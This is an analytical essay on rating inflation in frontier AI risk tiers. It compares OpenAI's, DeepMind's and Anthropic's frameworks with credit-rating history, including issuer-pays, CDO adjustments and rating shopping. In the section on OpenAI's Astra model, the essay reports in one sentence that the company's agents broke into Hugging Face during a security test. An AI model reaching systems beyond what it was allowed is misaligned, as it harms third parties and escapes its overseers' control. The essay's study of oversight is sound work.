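# Rating inflation in the risk tiers of frontier AI models

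## How AI risk tiers work and what an inflated rating would be

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, sort them into a few tiers according to the serious harm each could help cause. A model that could help an expert design a new biological weapon belongs in a higher tier than one that could help an amateur make a known one. The tier determines which safeguards the company must have in place before it releases the model and, at the highest tier, during development. Usually the same company writes the scale, runs the tests and decides the tier.

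The rules for this sorting sit in a safety framework, a policy in which the developer publicly links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of them, all but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, used capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company must strengthen its safeguards. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

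The frameworks began as voluntary promises. Lawmakers have since asked for something similar, but they still let developers set the thresholds themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds, which may have several tiers. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

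So the developer that benefits from a favourable rating both defines the tiers and assigns the rating. Bond markets have had a version of this problem for decades, and their record is the main reason to ask whether AI risk ratings drift toward favourable results.

### One model's path to a tier

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

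In biology, for instance, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole engineering cycle without a human. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. There is no named tier below High because OpenAI dropped its old "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had no practical role.

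To decide whether a model gets a designation, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance to signal that the model may qualify. The testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

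The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an outside evaluation or an attempt by experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including test scores and how far it trusts the tests, so the scores alone don't decide the finding.

If the model is over a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group judges whether this is enough and makes a recommendation, but "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. The framework defines this as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation.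 Only the board is above the chief executive. It can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them.

Everyone along this chain depends on a report written by someone further down, so it matters who does the testing. At OpenAI, this is now in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

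OpenAI applied this procedure to Astra, a model it released in September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Earlier models had reached only High. A model is Critical in this area if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. After this provisional finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

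By 1 September OpenAI had reached a firm finding. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A model can get a perfect score because its training data included the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, and discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI placed the model at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" finding, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

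These posts disclose a fair amount about the evidence but very little about how the company chose the tier. They always attribute the conclusion to the company and don't mention the advisory group. An outsider can compare the test results with the wording of the threshold, but can't tell whether anyone inside the company argued for a different tier or how close the decision was.

A worse tier also brings delays and extra computing, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates. Because Astra might be Critical, the company applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model, and on 18 August a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them into secure environments. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much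 computing as the work being monitored. Some of the delay came instead from a two-week pause in training after OpenAI's agents, during a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, a company that rates its model just below Critical avoids much of this burden. OpenAI deserves some credit for reaching the more burdensome conclusion about Astra, though the results were so one-sided that it could hardly have reached another.

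OpenAI applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra almost word for word. In the August post, it also promised to develop the framework further to fit more capable models.

OpenAI (2026) introduced a second scale for legal purposes on 28 May, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new scale, set out in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over a model. In the first two areas, Tier 2 and Tier 3 closely match High and Critical, and Tier 1 is a named level below High. The harms it covers start much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. On the burden of proof, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. This describes past practice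 and is not a binding rule, but OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra in August.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's framework is based on critical capability levels, the points at which a model without any mitigation may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and works out the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.0, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* excerpts, has separate levels for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The first level for weapons, for example, covers models that could give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Like OpenAI, the company has a short list of thresholds and must decide whether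 a model has crossed each one.

Anthropic used to have the most literal tiers of the three. Its AI Safety Levels, whose name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, originally described both a model and the protections around it, and later only the protections. Since version 3 of its policy, in February 2026, the company has used the levels to describe safeguards already in place. It no longer uses them to fix in advance what future models will need, because a specific list of controls had proved "overly rigid".

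Anthropic has replaced the list with written arguments. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic goes through each threat, gives the evidence about its models, discusses whether they have crossed the capability thresholds that the policy still contains, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

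The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway.

A reasoned report gives someone looking for inflated ratings more to challenge than a one-word label does, but it is harder to compare across models and years. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, noting that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly.

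### Bond grades run the other way

A company or government that borrows money by selling bonds is an issuer. Buyers want to know how likely the issuer is to repay them in full and on time, but few can work that out for thousands of bonds. Credit rating agencies, of which S&P, Moody's and Fitch are by far the largest, give their opinion as a letter grade. S&P's grades run from AAA, the best, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the issuer has already defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades, making about twenty steps in all. Moody's uses slightly different labels (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on) for much the same purpose.

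The step from BBB− to BB+ matters more than the others. Bonds at BBB− or better count as investment grade, and those at BB+ or below are speculative grade, or "junk". Many pension funds, insurers and other big investors work under rules that limit or forbid speculative bonds, so an issuer that slips a single notch across the line can lose a good share of its potential lenders and have to offer the rest more interest. The difference in risk between BBB− and BB+ may be no bigger than between any other two neighbouring ratings, but it has bigger consequences because rules depend on it. The same goes for the difference between an AI model just below High and one just above it.

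Unlike a high bond grade, which means safety, a high AI tier means danger, so the equivalent of an AAA bond is a model in the lowest tier. "Favourable" always means the rating that brings fewer burdens.

| | Bond (S&P's scale) | AI model (OpenAI's scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable rating | AAA | Below High |
| Line with heavy consequences | BBB− to BB+ | Below High to High |
| Least favourable rating | D | Critical |
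| Adverse revision | Downgrade | Move up to High or Critical |

The comparison with bond ratings is inexact. A D rating records a default that has happened, while Critical describes something a model could do. More importantly, an agency grading a bond considers any collateral that would reduce losses in a default, whereas OpenAI sets the tier on capability alone and judges the safeguards separately. This is how Astra could be in the worst tier and on sale in the same week. It also means that a generous assessment of the safeguards would not affect the tier.

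### Inflation, compression, error and change

Rating inflation means giving a model a more favourable rating than the evidence available to the rater at the time supported.

Suppose a developer's tests and experts leave a one-in-three chance that a model meets the High threshold. If the developer's standard is to assume a model has crossed the threshold unless it can rule that out, the model belongs at High. A developer that puts it in a lower tier has inflated the rating, even if better tests a year later show that the model never had the capability. Now suppose every reasonable test came out low and the experts agreed, but six months after release a user finds a technique that brings out the dangerous behaviour. The tier was too favourable, but the developer made an honest error.

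The usual way to tell inflation from honest error is to look at many ratings together, because honest errors should fall on both sides. This only partly works for AI models. OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to get performance out of it. Testers who faithfully report what they saw will therefore tend to repeatedly rate models as safer than they are. But they know their tests have this limitation, and that knowledge is part of the evidence. A developer that treats the scores as the model's full capability and adds no margin has inflated the rating by the definition above, quite possibly in good faith.

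Ratings are easier to inflate when the evidence is less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confident rule-outs (findings that a model does not reach a threshold) were becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so as not to rely on the rule-out alone. The admission isn't evidence of inflation, but it does mean that two careful people could read the same results differently. A mild preference for the reading that would mean fewer safeguards can then affect the rating without anyone noticing.

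Ratings can also change because circumstances have changed, as when an issuer pays off its debts and deserves a better grade. The High threshold for cybersecurity refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so if everyone's software became much harder to break into, the same model might really drop below it. The biology threshold is steadier because it compares the model with the tools of 2021. New scaffolding can also make a released model more dangerous without changing the model itself, which leaves its old tier too favourable. Inflation begins when the developer learns of this and doesn't change the tier.

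Compression is a separate problem, in which different cases are crowded into the same tier, making the tier less informative about each. If ten models are spread across the range from High to just short of Critical, all ten can be correctly rated High, but a customer can't tell the weakest from the strongest by their ratings. This is less of a problem for bond investors, whose scale has about twenty steps, than for someone using a scale with two thresholds.

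Inflation can compress ratings into one tier, as lenient marking fills a class with top grades. Ordinary progress can do the same, as successive models pass the High threshold and stay in that tier. Many models rated High are therefore only weak evidence of generous rating. A cluster just below a threshold would be more suspicious, especially if crossing it would place heavy burdens on the developer.

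### Where a tier can become too favourable

The most obvious source of inflation is weak testing, which makes a model look safer than it is and needn't be deliberate. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, in October 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step. Both omissions lower scores. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it deserves credit for publishing the lapse. Ratings can also be inflated by how people interpret the scores. Under OpenAI's procedure, when automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below High without ordering a deep dive. Scores above those thresholds don't bind the group either.

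A developer can also test carefully but be lenient about how it defines the tier. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. Whoever decides how good "highly performant" is sets the threshold, without changing the framework's wording. A developer can also change the wording, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that it had proved difficult to pin down. When a new wording leaves the latest model on the favourable side of the threshold, the revision may fix a flawed definition or make an allowance for the model, and readers can seldom tell which from the text alone.

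The obligations attached to a tier can also weaken, so that a model keeps its tier but the tier requires less. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed the security practices required for a High model. For Critical, OpenAI left the standard for later and promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet it. It therefore had to work out what Critical required while Astra, its first Critical model, was already in development, and then judge whether it had met those requirements. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its own safeguards stay stricter than the competitor's. Even then, the label would stay Critical, so someone who follows only the labels would miss the change.

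At Anthropic these places are harder to separate because the company uses a single Risk Report to weigh the evidence, consider whether a model has crossed a threshold, and argue that its safeguards are good enough. The same two executives approve the whole report.

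## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own ratings

For about sixty years, credit rating agencies made their money by selling ratings to investors. John Moody began selling the first ratings in April 1909, and *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that bond yields moved in response. An agency that graded too generously risked losing the investors who paid for its ratings. During the 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, issuers both choose and pay the agencies that grade their bonds (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, 2010).

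A letter grade is hard to sell to investors because one subscriber can repeat it to any number of people who haven't paid. Bongaerts (2019) includes this free-riding in an economic model of the industry in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but still can't take over the market, partly because of free-riding.

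Ratings also became more valuable to issuers around this time. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to base brokers' capital requirements partly on the ratings of the bonds they held. The SEC worried that firms would supply high ratings to meet brokers' demand for them, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

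Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In between, the same bond could have a grade from Moody's, paid for by its issuer, and another from S&P, paid for by investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave the same bond a higher grade than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's grades too.

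Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise was modest, about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its grades only for issuers that were likely to bring it higher fees or that had weaker credit and so gained more from a better grade. If S&P had decided that its old standard was too harsh, it should have raised other grades as well.

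*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests that the higher grades were better informed. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This interpretation is plausible because a paying client may tell its agency more, and the extra information would matter most for weaker companies. It is less clear why the information should matter more when the fee is higher. The switch very probably raised S&P's grades, but it is less certain that it raised them beyond what the evidence supported.

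### How CDOs became mostly AAA

The evidence is stronger for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The designer of a CDO pools loans, bonds or mortgage securities and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. If the lower tranches of a $100 million pool add up to $30 million, investors in the top $70 million lose nothing until the pool has lost $30 million. This lets a designer turn fairly risky loans into mostly AAA securities. The designer also decides where to divide the tranches, and a larger AAA tranche makes the whole CDO easier to sell.

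To rate a CDO, an agency first simulates how many of the underlying borrowers might default, allowing for the fact that defaults tend to cluster. It then finds the loss that the pool has only a tiny chance of exceeding. Fitch set that chance at 0.08% for an AAA rating over seven years. If that loss is 30% of the pool, the top 70% qualifies for AAA. But a committee makes the final decision and can depart from the model.

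*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the output of the agency's model and the ratings it gave. On average, the model supported an AAA tranche of 63.4% of the CDO, but the actual tranche was 75.5%, nearly a fifth larger. The agency adjusted upward in 84% of cases.

The agency added the most to the AAA shares of the CDOs that did worst in its model. The fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares in the model averaged 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing to the fifth with the largest shares. CDOs of very different quality therefore ended up with AAA tranches of more similar size, so the adjustments compressed the ratings and may also have inflated them.

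Griffin and Tang found that the factors agencies cite for overruling their models explained almost none of the adjustments. These factors include insurance, access to emergency cash and the experience of the CDO's manager. They are hard to simulate and may give a committee good reason to overrule a model. Extra collateral, which should have justified a larger AAA tranche, was associated with a smaller adjustment.

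Later downgrades give a better test of whether the committee had relevant information that the model left out. If it did, CDOs with large upward adjustments should have held up at least as well as the rest, but the agency was more likely to downgrade them, and by more, up to July 2009. This remained true when Griffin and Tang compared CDOs of the same type and year. In their estimate with the most controls, an average-sized adjustment was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of a worse downgrade. So the committee's adjustments had made the ratings less accurate, and the agency's own model had already produced less favourable ones.

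Griffin and Tang show that the agency's discretionary adjustments mostly favoured the issuer and didn't improve the ratings. The study has no data on fees, however, and can't rule out some unmeasured reason for the adjustments. A committee that thought all CDOs should look alike might have made the same mistake without thinking about money.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency wasn't applying its published standard. Until the end of March 2007, only about 1% of the AAA tranches met its AAA limit on the probability of default. More than nine in ten met only the AA limit. The agency was stricter than its published limits for grades of BBB and below, but those made up only about 5% of the rated debt. Around 1 April 2007, it began applying the published limits to new CDOs, but kept using its earlier limits for existing ones. Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of the change. The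 looser AAA limit added only 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche, much less than the committee's adjustments. Taking both into account, they estimate that the average AAA tranche deserved BBB, and that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by about $86 billion.

### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities (CDOs, mortgage securities and similar products). Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010). The average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. During the wave of corporate bankruptcies from 2000 to 2002, corporate rating changes averaged only 1.8 notches.

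Moody's benchmark for its top rating was an expected loss of less than $16 over five years on a $1 million bond. Between January 2007 and mid-2010, rating agencies downgraded $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities and $564 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. CDOs from 2006 that held mortgage securities did worst. Moody's had downgraded more than 90% of their top-rated notes by the end of 2008, and over 80% of those notes eventually failed to make promised principal payments.

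These figures are weaker evidence of inflation than the study of adjustments. American house prices had fallen 31% from their peak by early 2009, and Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute much of the collapse in ratings to statistical models that didn't allow for defaults rising together across the whole economy. Because most CDOs had a similar structure, the same mistake affected thousands of ratings at once. Raters who trusted a bad model made an honest error, though an enormous one. The adjustments are harder to excuse because they went beyond what even this overly optimistic model supported.

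### Agencies that investors pay

Some smaller agencies still charge investors, so researchers can compare their ratings with those of the big three. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Moody's deliberately tries to keep its ratings stable, but this explained only part of the delay. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

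Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company followed its credit risk more closely and S&P's rating changes became more informative. Xia argues that S&P had more reason to worry about its reputation once clients could compare its ratings with an independent opinion. Earlier researchers had found that ratings got worse when the newcomer was a third agency paid by issuers.

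More recently, however, Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay and found no general advantage for either arrangement. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. The issuer-paid agencies evidently differed enough from one another to hide any effect of who paid.

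Investors also have a stake in ratings, since those who already hold a bond don't want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters lean toward their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company's investors are more sophisticated.

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) doubts that payment was the main problem. S&P kept many structured ratings too high from 2007 to 2009, when there was almost no new business to win, and he takes this as a sign of poor skill. He has a point, but an agency can still worry about future business when current sales are low. According to the statement of facts S&P agreed to in its later settlement with the US Justice Department, company executives complained that S&P had declined to downgrade poorly performing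 assets because it worried about losing business (quoted in Griffin and Nickerson, 2020, *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*). Lucas is probably right that changing who pays wouldn't be enough to make a weak rater accurate.

### When honesty pays

The agencies have traditionally argued that the need to protect their reputation keeps them honest. Issuers pay for a rating only because investors believe it, so an agency that sells favourable ratings makes its ratings worthless.

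Economists have tried to work out when this holds. A much simplified version of their reasoning starts with an agency that can earn an extra profit *g* today by inflating a rating. Investors will find out with probability *p*, and the agency will then lose future profits worth *V*. Honesty pays if

*p* × *V* > *g*.

If inflating a rating brings in $1 million and exposure would cost $50 million, the agency makes more money by being honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 2%. It makes more by inflating if the chance is lower or the client is valuable enough.

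Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modelled an agency that rates complex products and may also have other income. They found that reputation is enough to keep the agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from other business, which it would risk losing by inflating ratings. Once complex products bring in most of the money, the agency can profit by building a reputation through honest ratings and then using it up on inflated ones.

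Agencies are also more likely to understate risk in a boom, according to the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009). More investors then take ratings at face value, which raises *g*, and fewer bonds fail soon enough to damage the agency's reputation, which lowers *p*. The paper suggests making issuers pay before they learn their rating, and publishing every rating an agency produces.

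Griffin and Tang's data fit this only partly. The agency's adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and then grew every year, which is consistent with a boom. But they were largest in 2007, at 18.2 points, when house prices were already falling and exposure should have seemed more likely. Perhaps the agency was slow to notice, or perhaps pressure to complete deals grew as the market weakened, but the models don't show which.

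### Corporate ratings may have become stricter

Ordinary corporate bonds should be the best test of whether payment by issuers steadily pushes ratings upward, since their issuers have been paying since the 1970s. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found that S&P instead became stricter. They estimated how S&P's ratings of non-financial companies from 1985 to 2009 depended on debt, profits, size, volatility and other characteristics, then compared how S&P would have rated the same company in different years. Its rating would have been about one notch lower in 1995 than in 1985, two notches lower in 2001, and just over three notches lower in 2009, enough to turn a AAA into a AA−.

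If the companies had really become riskier in ways that the estimate missed, default rates within each grade should have stayed about the same. In 2011 the three economists could draw no firm conclusion, because recessions cause most of the variation in defaults. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, Baghai and colleagues report that defaults fell significantly among both investment-grade and speculative-grade companies. The companies that the stricter standards had hurt most also paid less interest than others with the same rating, apparently because lenders thought their ratings were too harsh.

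Other researchers dispute how general the trend is. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* (Alp, 2013) found that standards for investment-grade companies tightened from 1985 to 2002 while those for speculative-grade companies loosened. From 2002 to 2007, ratings became about 1.5 notches stricter. *The myth of tightening credit rating standards in the market* attributes most of the apparent change to two stock-market measures in the earlier statistical models, and finds little tightening when it compares each company with the average company of its time. The size of the trend is uncertain, but none of this work shows the general loosening that a simple theory of issuer-pays would predict.

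Rating agencies can tighten their standards overall and still favour particular clients. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a Disney loan from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but one from A to A− could cost up to $225,000 a year. Agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when doing so would cost it more, which shouldn't happen if ratings depended only on credit risk. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between cases, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26% of the average chance.

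The effect was stronger for the agencies' more profitable clients. To test whether companies were hiding bad news, Herpfer and Maturana also looked at borrowers hit by a publicly visible fall in commodity prices, and found that the agencies still favoured those with more to lose. This looks like catering, the loosening of a standard to keep a client. It stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis and the settlements in which S&P and Moody's promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. That period partly overlaps with the years in which Baghai and colleagues found standards tightening, so an agency can evidently become stricter on average while going easy on the clients for whom strictness would be expensive.

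An AI developer could likewise make its framework stricter every year and still rate a model favourably when it is close to a threshold that would be costly to cross.

### Which market frontier AI resembles

Debt with the same grade has defaulted at very different rates depending on its type. Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reports a study of thirty years of Moody's data in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated structured securities. Issuers paid for both kinds of rating, so payment alone can't explain the difference.

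Complexity is part of the explanation. Outsiders can read a company's accounts and watch its share price, so an agency that ignores obvious trouble looks foolish. A CDO is much harder for them to examine. In 2020 Griffin and Nickerson compared the ratings of company loans with those of the CDOs built from them. Between March and August, as the pandemic hit, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the loans but only about 2% of the CDO tranches. Some gap is expected because lower tranches absorb losses first, but the agencies' models implied that the damage had spread fairly evenly across tranches. Under S&P's main modelling criteria, 8% of the AAA tranches no longer qualified for that rating, but S&P hadn't downgraded any of them. More tranches would have failed those criteria if managers hadn't bought loans that looked safer in the models.

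Structured products also came from a few large, repeat clients. Herpfer and Maturana cite several studies in which agencies gave more optimistic ratings to the issuers that brought them the most business. Moody's corporate database covers more than 11,000 borrowers, few of which could hurt the agency much by leaving.

The products were also new. Agencies had rated corporate bonds through many recessions, but there had hardly been time for anyone to learn whether their CDO ratings were right. Annual CDO sales rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. About three-quarters of the assets in the CDOs that failed worst came from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Baghai and colleagues also point to a model by Opp, Opp and Harris in which rating inflation depends on how complex the securities are and how heavily regulators rely on the ratings. If a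 regulation rewards investors for holding AAA debt, they have less reason to care whether the rating is accurate.

Frontier AI looks more like structured products on most of these points. Outsiders have difficulty checking the evidence, since the tests that matter often use a version of the model that the public never gets. There are few developers, and the record is only a few years long. The obligations tied to tiers are also growing, which makes a favourable designation more valuable.

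The comparison with large clients is less exact, because a developer that rates its own model has no client to lose. It gains from a favourable tier by avoiding delays and safeguards. Its safety staff may face more pressure than a rating agency does, because an agency can refuse one CDO and wait for the next, while the staff have no other company's models to rate.

A developer also stands to lose much more of its reputation in a disaster than the rating agencies did, because it would have built the model that caused the harm. It therefore has a strong reason to find out privately how dangerous the model is, but less reason to announce an unfavourable tier if it thinks its safeguards will prevent the harm anyway.

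The chance of exposure, *p*, could be very low. Some corporate bonds default every year, which gives investors a regular check on the agencies. OpenAI's thresholds concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and a model in too favourable a tier may never cause harm on that scale. Nobody would then have an obvious reason to question its tier.

Griffin and Tang could find the adjustments without using defaults because the agency had recorded both what its model supported and what its committee decided. OpenAI's procedure similarly produces indicative thresholds and final designations, but a comparable study would need both for many models, along with the test results.

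## How shopping among raters produces favourable ratings

Published ratings can be inflated even if every rater is scrupulous. If an issuer can collect several honest opinions and publish the one it likes best, the published rating will tend to be too favourable. Economists call this rating shopping. It differs from the CDO case, in which the rating agency overruled its own model when it enlarged the AAA tranches. Rating shopping is relevant to AI because a developer that tests its own models sees every result before anyone else does.

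### Honest assessors and an inflated tier

Suppose a model's true capability is 1 unit above the threshold for a higher-risk tier. Assessors' errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 unit, so about two-thirds of their results fall within 1 unit of the truth. An assessor places the model below the threshold only if they underestimate its capability by more than 1 unit, which happens 16% of the time.

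Suppose the developer instead hires three assessors whose errors are independent, and publishes only the lowest result. The probability that all three place the model above the threshold is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one places it below and the developer gets a favourable rating. With five assessors, the chance of a favourable rating rises to 58%. The lowest of five results is on average 1.16 units below the true value, so the typical published result falls below the threshold even though no assessor has biased a measurement.

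The developer can commission the assessments one at a time and stop at the first favourable one. Its chance of getting a favourable assessment from up to three assessors is still 40%. In many of those cases the first assessor makes the mistake, so there is no rejected assessment to find.

Assessors rarely make independent errors, because they use similar methods and miss similar things. If their errors were identical, a second assessment would repeat the first and the chance would stay at 16%. The table also shows a correlation of 0.5, and the case where the developer must disclose every assessment and the reader takes the average.

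| Chance that the model lands below the threshold | 1 assessor | 3 assessors | 5 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result counts, independent errors | 16% | 40% | 58% |
| Lowest result counts, correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 32% | 41% |
| Average of all results, independent errors | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Average of all results, correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Independent assessors are therefore the most useful kind both to a reader who sees all their results and to a developer who wants to hide some. Disclosing just the number of assessments would help. A reader who knows that a published result is the lowest of three can add back about 0.85 units, because the lowest of three is too low by that much on average.

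### Why complexity makes it worse

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model this kind of selection in a securities market. An issuer can ask an agency for a private "shadow rating" and, after seeing it, decide whether to get another from a second agency. The issuer can then pay to publish one or both ratings, or publish neither. Each rating equals the asset's true value plus random noise, so neither agency is biased. Investors then bid for the asset. Hiding the lower rating makes the asset look more valuable, but publishing both makes investors more certain of its value, and they pay more for certainty because they dislike risk.

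Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset more complex if its ratings are noisier. Two ratings of a simple asset are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by choosing between them. Noisier ratings differ more, and the better one is more flattering. In the AI example, the chance that at least one of three independent assessors places the model below the threshold is 7% if the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5, 40% if it is 1, and 67% if it is 2.

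This could explain why so many ratings went wrong only in the 2000s, around the financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that issuers had always been able to shop for ratings but gained little from it until complex securities made up more of the market. An issuer who plans to shop may even design a more complex asset to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from.

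The effect eventually reverses, because investors largely ignore extremely noisy ratings and issuers stop paying for them. In the paper's numerical example, as complexity increases, the issuer buys one rating, then two, then one again, then none, and the bias rises before it collapses. This limit may not apply to AI tiers, because a tier determines the developer's obligations even when outsiders have little trust in the tests behind it.

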